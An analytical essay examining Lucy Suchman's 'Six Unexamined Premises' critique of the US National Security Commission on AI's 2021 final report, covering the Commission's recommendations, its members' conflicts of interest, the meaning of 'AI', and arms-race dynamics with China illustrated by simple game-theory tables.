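# Lucy Suchman's "Six Unexamined Premises" and the US National Security Commission on AI

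## What did the Commission recommend, and how did Suchman answer it?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or "the Commission") was a federal advisory body that worked from 2019 to 2021 on how the United States should develop and use AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In March 2021 the Commission sent the President and Congress a final report of about 750 pages, warning that the country was unprepared for an age of military AI and could lose its technological lead to China. Within weeks Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied computing since around 1980, answered with "Six Unexamined Premises", an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York that studies the social effects of AI. She objected less to any single recommendation than to the assumptions behind the recommendations.

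### The mandate and the two convictions

Congress created the Commission through Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual acts that set the Pentagon's budget and policies. According to the preface of the Commission's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security and defence. The topics Congress told it to cover included competitiveness, technological advantage, research investment, the workforce, international cooperation, the risks of military use, and ethics.

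Congress asked the Commission how to advance AI for defence, not whether to. Before the commissioners first met, Congress had therefore already settled some of what Suchman later called unexamined, though the mandate's items on risk, ethics and cooperation left them room to reopen it.

Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who published recommendations as they worked. Congress wrote some of these into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out. The commissioners also held five public plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The preface presents this openness as a guiding principle, but court rulings also required some of it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, sued the Commission in 2019, and a federal court ruled first that it had to release records on request and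 then, in June 2020, that it had to hold open meetings. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Young, 2021) records that the Commission delivered the final report on 1 March 2021 with the approval of all 15 members. Eric Horvitz was himself a commissioner and led the group's work on ethics.

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* starts from two convictions. The first is that computers' growing ability to do what once took human intelligence is "world altering". A machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person confers an advantage in any field, civilian or military, and the countries and companies that use such machines will gain enormous power. The second is that AI is widening a "window of vulnerability" that the United States has already entered. Its technological predominance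 is under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and China has the means and the ambition to become the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change".

At its strongest, the commissioners' case is that AI is a dual-use technology rather than a single weapon that a country can decline to build. It is often open-source and getting cheaper, so terrorists and criminals will have it as well as states. They argue that human operators cannot keep up with cyber attacks, drone swarms or missile raids that run at machine speed, so a defender without AI loses even if it never wanted the contest. They also think it is unsafe to wait until the technology is better understood. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, borrow a dilemma from Henry Kissinger: leaders have most freedom to act when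 they know least, and by the time they know enough, that freedom has often gone. Schmidt and Work add that China already uses AI for surveillance and repression, so it matters who leads. Their most concrete point, which doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, is that a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips.

### What the Commission urged

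The Commission's best-known recommendation was that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon this meant a common digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood the technology, faster purchasing, new concepts of how to fight, and the retirement of weapons ill-suited to AI-enabled war. The executive summary does not quantify readiness. The commissioners told the Pentagon to set its own performance goals, which makes it hard to say whether anyone met the target.

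The Commission wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a start of $2 billion in 2022. Schmidt and Work described the $40 billion they sought to expand federal AI research as "a modest down payment". They put the cost of reviving American chipmaking at perhaps $35 billion and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the coming years. For comparison, they cited the interstate highways, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

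The Commission wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, through subsidies at home and export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. It also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President, a digital service academy to train government technologists, and easier immigration for skilled workers. It called the shortage of talent the greatest obstacle to being ready by 2025.

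The Commission advised against seeking a global ban on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It thought a ban was neither feasible nor in the American interest. It proposed more narrowly that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to say the same. It also recommended opening talks with competitors on how AI affects stability in a crisis, and working towards international standards for developing and testing autonomous weapons. Other chapters dealt with the reliability of AI systems and with privacy and civil rights. The commissioners therefore wrote about risk at some length, but Suchman disputes the premises they started from.

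### How much of it became policy

The Commission was designed to get laws passed. Eleven days after delivering the final report, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the same two convictions in *Joint Written Testimony* to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, and pointed out that they had supplied draft legislation and draft executive orders with their advice. Two years later, Schmidt explained this approach at an event co-hosted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. He said a friend with a doctorate on commissions had told him that most of them fail because people admire the report and then nothing happens, so the staff wrote bills for inclusion in the annual defence act. According to the transcript, FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), Schmidt estimated that "something like two-thirds" of that draft legislation was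 now in the act.

A much lower figure is that about 20 per cent of the recommendations had been carried out by December 2024, through Congress or the executive. It is cited to two documents, Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* and a House task force report of December 2024. The Stanford summary doesn't contain the figure, and it covers a law signed in December 2021, so it could hardly measure progress up to 2024. Only the House report could be the basis, and the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. It need not contradict Schmidt's, because he was counting draft legislation, while the 20 per cent is a share of all the recommendations, many of which only the executive branch could carry out. He was also estimating, from the stage, the success of a body he had chaired.

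The Stanford summary is more useful for what Congress did in that one year. Section 247 of the act required the secretary of defence to say whether the department intended to carry out each of the Commission's recommendations to the Pentagon, and to give a plan or a reason for refusing. Section 226 ordered the department to set objectives and performance measures for AI, much as the commissioners had asked. Congress plainly treated the final report as an agenda, though requiring a response to a recommendation falls short of adopting it.

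The Pentagon had less success meeting the 2025 deadline. In the month the final report came out, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, named culture and process as the biggest barriers to adoption, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later took up the Commission's warning about talent and concluded that the Pentagon could plan its AI workforce better by aligning its staffing plan with its other strategies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI, even as officials described use as surging. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number of users of commercial AI tools at 80,000 in December 2025, the last month of the target year.

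The number of people who use commercial tools is a poor measure of whether an army can fight with AI, because a force could be strong in targeting or logistics even if most of its clerks had never opened a chatbot. But the Commission had asked for the foundations of "widespread integration" by 2025, and integration does not seem to be widespread. According to an article on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy in War on the Rocks, a defence analysis outlet, adoption will stay within a handful of early-adopter offices without more work on policy, workforce and infrastructure.

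The Commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt funded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired the team behind the final report.

### Suchman and the six premises

Suchman came to these questions from anthropology. She arrived at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) around 1980 as a doctoral student, "immersed in studies of face-to-face human interaction", as she puts it in Gross and Suchman (2021), *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross*. While she was there, President Reagan promoted a shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", and the Pentagon began a Strategic Computing Initiative to bring AI into every part of the armed forces. With Severo Ornstein, a colleague in PARC's computer science laboratory, Suchman organised Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group's first concern was the automation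 of command and control for nuclear weapons, and its members explained why they thought it was a very bad idea.

Suchman and the Commission both wanted humans alone to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about everything below the nuclear threshold.

She gave this history in an interview on 9 April 2021 with Justin Hendrix, the editor of the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press (Hendrix 2021, *AI and National Security*). She said the Strategic Computing Initiative was very similar to much of what was going on in 2021. She had followed the Commission's public plenaries, and before them the work of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt also chaired. She does not claim to be neutral. She told Hendrix that the Vietnam War shaped her and that, as a US citizen, she does not feel that a strategy of global dominance makes her more secure. She also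 sat on the advisory board of AI Now, which published the essay. None of this counts against her arguments, but it is relevant because she emphasizes the commissioners' own interests.

Hendrix went through the essay with Suchman premise by premise. Each premise is an assumption that Suchman says the Commission took for granted in its final report. The list below follows the order and substance of their conversation. Its wording may differ from the essay's, because Hendrix often stated a premise and Suchman then discussed it.

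1. National security comes from military advantage, which in turn comes from AI dominance, a lead in AI large enough to secure military and economic superiority over rivals.
2. The Commission is an independent body without conflicts of interest, although many of its members came from large technology companies.
3. AI is a coherent field of technology.
4. The United States is in an AI arms race with China, each side building up in response to the other.
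5. The limits and vulnerabilities of today's AI are reasons to invest more in it.
6. Autonomous weapon systems are inevitable.

Suchman told Hendrix that the most fundamental issues had been "very carefully placed outside the frame of the discussion". This criticism makes two separate charges. The first is that the commissioners assumed something without arguing for it, which anyone can check against their text. The second is that what they assumed is false, or at least doubtful, which takes evidence about the world to show. Either charge can hold without the other, since a commission can assume something true, or argue at length for something false, in which case "unexamined" is the wrong complaint.

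The premises also have to be judged separately. Someone might accept that China and the United States are racing and still deny that the race has to end in autonomous weapons. The second premise is about the authors, and even a clear conflict of interest would not settle whether the other five are true.

### How readers received the essay

A search for the essay's title turns up only one piece that engages with it, Hendrix's friendly interview with Suchman. Hendrix reminded her that China was spending billions on AI but mostly invited her to explain herself, so the interview brought her argument to a wider audience without challenging it much. The search found no reply from a commissioner. This is weak evidence that the commissioners ignored her, because the search would miss a reply that didn't name the essay, though nothing suggests that they felt obliged to answer.

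Most of what came afterwards is Suchman's own work. In 2022 she published *Imaginaries of omniscience*, a peer-reviewed article on the Pentagon's attempts to automate military intelligence. She and two computing researchers then examined Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023 to see how military money reaches academic AI research, and published *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). In a further essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, she questions the narratives behind the billions spent on algorithmic warfare and calls for the money to go to de-escalation and negotiated settlements instead. These works develop her case much further than she could in an essay written within weeks of the final report, but they are not evidence that other people took the essay up.

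In July 2023 she also appeared on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 to discuss a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed drawn from *The Age of AI*, the book Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

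## Were dominance, the Commission's independence and the idea of "AI" left unexamined?

Suchman's complaint is strongest about the Commission's independence, because the commissioners introduced themselves to readers without mentioning their financial interests. Her complaint is right about one step of their reasoning on dominance but not about another. The commissioners had already conceded in print much of her point about the meaning of "AI" before she made it.

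### From security to AI dominance

The first premise Suchman identifies is that the United States is secure only if it dominates militarily, dominates only if its weapons are technologically ahead, and keeps them ahead only if it leads in AI. She told Hendrix that all of this needs questioning, but she argues mainly against the claim that security requires dominance.

Suchman sees little sign that the United States is vulnerable. She said it spends as much on defence as the next ten most militarised countries combined and has roughly 800 bases around the world. She also thinks American dominance may create the hostility that Americans then arm themselves against, and she would rather see more spent on diplomacy and humanitarian aid.

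Her spending figure is still about right. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, slightly more than the next nine countries combined. The number of bases depends on what counts as a base. The anthropologist David Vine and colleagues found about 750 sites abroad in 2021, while the Congressional Research Service, using a narrower definition, found at least 128 in 2024.

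The commissioners would have accepted that the country was strong. Their argument was about the trend: they said its technological lead was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The United States depended on a chip plant 110 miles from China despite having the largest defence budget in the world, and Suchman's figures are not evidence against that dependence.

But the commissioners' warning doesn't answer her other argument either. A shrinking lead is alarming only if the lead keeps a country safe. The commissioners came close to reopening this question in their March 2021 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), where they wrote that COVID-19 and climate change showed a "need to expand our conception of national security". But the same sentence still proposes AI as the remedy, calling for "innovative AI-enabled solutions".

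The Commission did explain why it would rather the United States led than China, which uses AI for repression. That is a reason to prevent Chinese dominance, but it doesn't show that only American dominance can do so, and the Commission left that assumption unexamined. It is harder to say whether the assumption is also false. Suchman doesn't settle this in the interview, where she refers to "a lot of good arguments" that militarism makes Americans less secure but doesn't go through them.

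When Suchman spoke to Hendrix about whether better technology leads to military success, she talked mostly about who profits from ever more expensive weapons. Her 2022 article on automating military intelligence has a better argument, about the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a widely used military model of how forces take in a situation and respond to it. Suchman argues that planners who rely on the model treat ambiguities on the ground as noise from which they can extract a clear signal. Going through the loop faster won't help if it is unclear who the enemy is.

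The Taliban fought a technologically superior opponent for 20 years and took Kabul five months after the final report came out. The commissioners could fairly reply that they were thinking of a war with China, where the enemy would be easier to identify and missiles might arrive faster than people could react.

The Commission argued at greatest length for the claim that AI in particular will decide who is ahead, with arguments about cyber attacks, drone swarms and the speed of machines, so "unexamined" is the wrong word for that claim.

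### Fifteen commissioners

The second premise is that the Commission was independent and had no conflicts of interest. The Commission published the names of its members and, in nearly every case, who nominated them. Six congressional committees were responsible for 12 of the 15 appointments, and the secretaries of defence and commerce made the other three.

| Commissioner | Position or background | Nominator |
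|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures; former head of Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defence | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory, run by Caltech | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies; former telecoms regulator | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
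| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary |
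| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, defence secretary |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | National Academies board on army research | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Google | James Mattis, defence secretary |

Suchman told Hendrix that the members were "basically" current and former senior managers of big tech companies, together with defence and intelligence officials and academics from universities with a lot of Pentagon money. This overstates big tech's share. Four commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, so counting Schmidt, five of the 15 came from big tech. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups on behalf of the CIA and other intelligence agencies, and Louie had been its first chief executive. Technology companies and their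 investors were still the largest group, and one of its members chaired the Commission.

Suchman also objects to Schmidt's remark at the Commission's January 2021 plenary: "We ended up with a representative team of America." The remark is hard to defend, since none of the 15 commissioners came from a civil liberties group, a trade union or a humanitarian organisation.

She concedes that the members were arguably there for their expertise. People who build AI systems know what they cost and how they fail, and a commission without them would have had to rely on what vendors told it. But Congress could have got that knowledge from witnesses without making vendors voting members.

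It is difficult to establish whether the commissioners' interests shaped their advice. In December 2022 the Pentagon shared a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies whose executives had sat on the Commission. But it had been trying to buy such a service since 2017, before the Commission existed. And the roughly $35 billion that the commissioners wanted for chipmaking would have gone to an industry with no seat on the Commission. The commissioners, several of whom sold AI, seem to have shared a belief that the country needed more of it.

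### The fight over open meetings

Congress called the Commission independent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) quotes the law, which set up "an independent Commission" within the executive branch. Independence of that kind means that no department dictates the findings, but the members could still have something to gain from them.

The opinion comes from the lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The court had already treated the Commission as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so government lawyers argued that it could not also be an advisory committee, a type of body that must meet in public. They added that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, and the law exempts committees made up entirely of such people. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected both arguments in June 2020. He noted that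 the members "have day jobs" and that the full Commission met only every other month. The outside jobs that Suchman objects to were therefore part of why the public had a right to watch the Commission's meetings.

In NSCAI's *Preface* the commissioners support their claim of transparency by citing about 15 hours of streamed deliberation and more than 2,500 pages released on request, but they don't mention the lawsuit. According to EPIC, the Commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, after more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others. By then it had already issued an initial and an interim report. When the public could finally watch, the commissioners had already decided what the problem was and were refining their recommendations.

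EPIC has no reason to flatter the Commission, yet it acknowledged that the Commission's final report recommended mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force on legal restrictions. EPIC objected that none of these was a binding limit on the use of AI. But a body that existed only to win orders for its members' employers would probably have asked for less oversight.

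### Schmidt's investments and the successor think tank

Most of the reporting on Schmidt's investments appeared after the Commission closed. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to the secretary of defence about articles by CNBC and Protocol, a technology news site. According to her letter, Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while he chaired the Commission.

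Warren called this a clear conflict of interest. But in her letter she mostly asked questions, such as whether Schmidt had received a waiver from the ethics rules, and she did not establish that he had broken any. He had told the government about a personal stake in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. EPIC obtained records showing that his ethics disclosure was 38 pages long, compared with the usual dozen or so. Officials therefore knew much more about his holdings than the public did.

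The criminal law that Warren cites bars such advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. A call for the whole government to spend more on AI may be too general to count. If so, Schmidt could have followed every rule and still had the kind of interest that Suchman worries about, since higher spending on AI would benefit someone who owns a lot of AI companies.

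In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million in 2019 into a fund that gave money to a Chinese investor in AI companies. That doesn't fit the theory that he talked up the Chinese threat purely for profit, because he also stood to gain if Chinese AI did well.

He kept both kinds of role after the Commission closed. In a disclosure form for a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), he named Rebellion Defense, SandboxAQ and Civis Analytics among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser. He also listed himself as a director of the Commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which he had founded within days of the Commission's closure. EPIC calls SCSP a "privatized version" of the Commission. That seems fair, since he set it up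 with Work and the Commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. As a private body, SCSP can make much the same case without having to meet in public.

Late in 2021, Suchman and Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, reviewed *The Age of AI*, which Schmidt co-wrote, for The American Prospect. They read the book as a companion to the final report and described SCSP as a "shadow lobbying organization" launched in time for the book tour. In their view, the report and the book both serve the big technology companies, mainly by presenting these companies as too important to the national interest to regulate or break up.

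Their best evidence is a list of the book's examples of AI. Most come from Google, its parent company or firms it had bought, including AlphaZero, which plays games, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The examples involving Facebook and Microsoft are mainly failures. But Google's companies produced many of the best-known results of that decade, so an author with no stake in Google might have chosen some of the same examples.

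### Do technology companies and the Pentagon want the same thing?

Suchman describes the Commission as a new form of the military-industrial complex with big tech in the lead, but her own account contains a counterexample. When Google employees learned that their work would help analyse drone footage for Project Maven, they protested, and Google withdrew. She told Hendrix that this shook the Pentagon and led both Google and the Defense Innovation Board to write ethics guidelines.

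That quarrel was between Google's staff and its managers. The managers gave way in 2018, and Google also promised that year not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Over the longer run, the episode fits Suchman's view of the companies' leaders fairly well.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits it less well, because the company itself refused. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not run autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was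 a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic objected to two uses of its models, not to military work in general. Even so, when a supplier goes to court against the Pentagon over how the Pentagon may use its product, their interests are not identical. This doesn't clear the commissioners, whose conflicts of interest depend on what they owned and whom they worked for. But it does mean that one can't infer a person's position on military AI just from their running an AI company.

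### What "AI" refers to

The third premise Suchman identifies is that AI is a coherent field. She told Hendrix that "AI" is largely a marketing term for data analytics, meaning statistical techniques that need huge amounts of well-formatted data. She cited Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who struggled when a reporter asked him to define AI and gave Netflix and Amazon recommendations as examples. She argued that those systems work because customers constantly supply tidy records of their choices, and because a bad recommendation hurts nobody. She suspects that many defence officials don't understand the technology and assume that somebody else does.

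The commissioners examined this premise and rejected it. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* calls AI "a constellation of technologies" and describes it as a stack of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and the work of integrating them. The commissioners admit in a footnote, as Suchman might, that current systems absorb biases from their data, are hard to interpret, need large amounts of labelled data and generalise poorly beyond narrow tasks.

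Elsewhere, the commissioners wrote about leadership in AI as if the constellation could have one leader. A country might be ahead in language models and behind in drone navigation, and the term "AI dominance" doesn't specify which of these matters. A better version of Suchman's charge is therefore that the commissioners examined the premise but then disregarded what they had found.

The commissioners can defend treating AI as one field. "Electronics" is a loose category too, and governments have sensibly tried to lead in it. Many different AI systems rely on the same advanced chips and the same small pool of engineers. These shared inputs, which the commissioners' recommendations on chips and talent addressed, give the field a practical unity, whatever one thinks of its name.

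Suchman (2023) took the argument further in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*. She observes that people disagree fiercely about whether AI is good or dangerous, but both sides assume that "AI" refers to a definite thing, and this assumption helps to attract investment. Critics who don't question it may end up reinforcing it. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes her as attributing AI's apparent solidity to "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters".

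Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make a similar point about protesters, whose posters attack killer robots, surveillance cameras and chatbots' water use under the single name "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing to the 1950s, when John McCarthy and colleagues needed a label to tie together assorted research problems for a funder. She says the systems sold as AI today are all separate and "purpose-built".

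That is no longer true of the most important systems, and Suchman's 2021 description is also out of date. A single general-purpose model in 2026 can write software, translate, interpret photographs and prove new theorems, and its developers didn't need a separate labelled dataset for each task. She also said that people have to assess whatever the systems produce, but a computer can now check a model's proof without anyone reading it. She was right that these models rest on statistical patterns in data, but she underestimated how much could be built on them. The commissioners' footnote about narrow systems is equally out of date, although they did list more general AI among the coming frontiers of research.

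Luccioni and LaCroix separate the question of whether AI systems have anything in common underneath from the question of whether the word "AI" picks out one set of things. This distinction helps to show what is left of Suchman's argument. General-purpose models have weakened the case that the systems have nothing in common, but the word is as loose as ever and still covers chatbots, film recommendations and software that scans drone video. A buyer who is impressed by a model that proves theorems has learned very little about whether a different system, also called AI, will work in a war.

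Officials have since made the label even looser. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*, a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" but left the legal definition unchanged. The Netflix recommendations that Shanahan fell back on would therefore presumably count as "Super Intelligence".

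## Are an arms race with China and autonomous weapons inevitable?

Suchman makes much the same argument against the premises that the United States is in an AI arms race with China and that autonomous weapon systems are inevitable. In both cases, she thinks people help bring about what they say they are only preparing for. She told Hendrix that automating war involves "a kind of self fulfilling prophecy". She also said that talk of arms races, and the investment it leads to, generates them.

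### Two loops

The arms race loop runs roughly as follows:

1. American officials say that China is racing the United States for the lead in AI.
2. Investment then looks like a necessity, so the United States builds up its military AI.
3. Chinese officials see the build-up and can't be sure that it is defensive, so they build up too.
4. American officials point to the Chinese build-up as proof that they were right.

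Suchman focuses on the first two steps and on who gains from them. The whole loop has a precedent in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the 1960s catching up.

Competition over speed can drive militaries to automate even without any talk of a race. An automated weapon reacts faster than a person, so whoever faces it has less time to respond. If people can't respond in that time, their commanders automate the response, which leaves the other side less time as well. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes an early statement of the problem by Robert Work, later the Commission's vice chair.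 In 2016 Work asked what would happen if rivals let "Terminators" make faster decisions: "even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

Suchman proposes slowing war down through agreements between states that leave more time for negotiation. She objects that the Commission treated the speed of automated war as a reason to automate more of it.

The commissioners conceded much of this. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's final report, they wrote that AI would probably speed up war "across the board" and leave less time to de-escalate. Yet in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, they told the Pentagon to assume in its planning that AI will be "ubiquitous on future battlefields", and added that the resulting concepts "can also drive future investments". If every major military plans on that assumption, AI will become ubiquitous on battlefields.

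Some evidence suggests that the speed is dangerous. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* describes wargames that the RAND Corporation ran in 2019, in which fast AI-guided forces occasionally escalated a crisis by accident. RAND's researchers also saw strong incentives for each side to use such forces early. Suppliers are already selling speed for real crises. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that the company Scale AI was urging the Pentagon to adopt "agentic warfare" and presenting "accelerated decision-making" as its main advantage.

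### Why the Commission thought the United States had to compete

In their executive summary, the commissioners wrote mostly of a "competition" and did not use the phrase "arms race". They wanted to win this competition because of China's ambition and the danger of facing machine-speed attacks without AI, but also because advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", so a country that falls behind may find it hard to catch up.

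In July 2017, a year before Congress created the Commission, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the commissioners did not invent China's ambition. But by then Work had spent several years in the Pentagon promoting AI and autonomy as a way to offset Russian and Chinese strength. When each country is responding to the other, it is hard to say which one started the race.

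Suchman overstated her case when she told Hendrix that the arms race framing "completely places outside the frame" any possibility of de-escalation. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China, as well as an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on one that the US and Soviet navies reached in 1972. Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) reports that arms control experts met the Commission's representatives in November 2020, and that the final report included all the experts' recommendations in some form. But the dialogue with China was meant for cooperation on problems such as climate change and for airing concerns about particular uses of technology, and its stated objectives did not include slowing the competition.

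### When talk can make a difference

Whether talk of a race can cause one depends on what each country wants. Two simple games illustrate this. In the tables below, each country either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone:

| | China holds back | China races |
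|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore races whatever it expects China to do. China reasons the same way, so both get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Talking makes no difference, because neither side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

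In an assurance game, each side would most like both to hold back:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The better choice for the United States now depends on what it expects China to do. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If a commission persuaded American leaders to lower their estimate of *p* from 60 to 40 per cent, it could start a race that neither country wanted.

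Two of the Commission's arguments amount to claims about these payoffs. First-mover advantages raise the payoff for racing alone, which is 3 in the assurance game. If it were 3.5, the United States would have to be more than two-thirds sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. Above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances are useless because the United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. The danger of facing machine-speed attacks without AI lowers the payoff for holding back alone, which is 1. If it were 0, the threshold would again be two-thirds. But however low that payoff goes, the United States would still hold back if it were certain that China would, so fear of being defenceless is a reason to demand very good assurances.

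Real countries also face this choice repeatedly. That can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish any cheating it detects.

### Is there an arms race?

Readers of the final report disagreed about this. Scharre's colleagues Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser welcomed the report in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They wrote that the American lead was shrinking rapidly and that policymakers must act, but didn't ask whether American policy affects how hard China competes. Klare, a specialist in arms control, thought it did. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he compared the Commission's warnings to Cold War claims of a weapons gap and predicted that its plan would "fuel a new arms race".

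Scharre denies that there is an arms race. He uses a 1979 definition, under which rivals in an arms race increase their military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, when 4 or 5 per cent is normal. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even doubling that would have added less than one per cent to total military spending. But Suchman's loop doesn't require such rapid growth in spending, because two countries can respond to each other's weapons for years without straining their budgets.

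Scharre accepts that something like the loop exists. He calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and he thinks it could produce an "arms race in speed". He compares this to financial markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes. Regulators can temporarily halt trading, but nobody can make states at war pause.

Scharre is at least as worried that militaries will skip tests because they believe they are in a race, a danger he had described in Foreign Affairs (2019). He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers were under time pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre therefore advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race". This advice is close to Suchman's position, but he wants the United States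 to keep competing and praises the Commission for devoting a chapter to the risks.

Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, had already argued for a mix of competition and cooperation. AI Now returned to the subject in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, which treats the supposed race as an argument that technology companies use to oppose regulation and seek government support. People who want restraint also talk about arms races. In a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, AI and robotics researchers warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pressed ahead with them.

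### The competition in 2026

The Commission was right that the competition would be close. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

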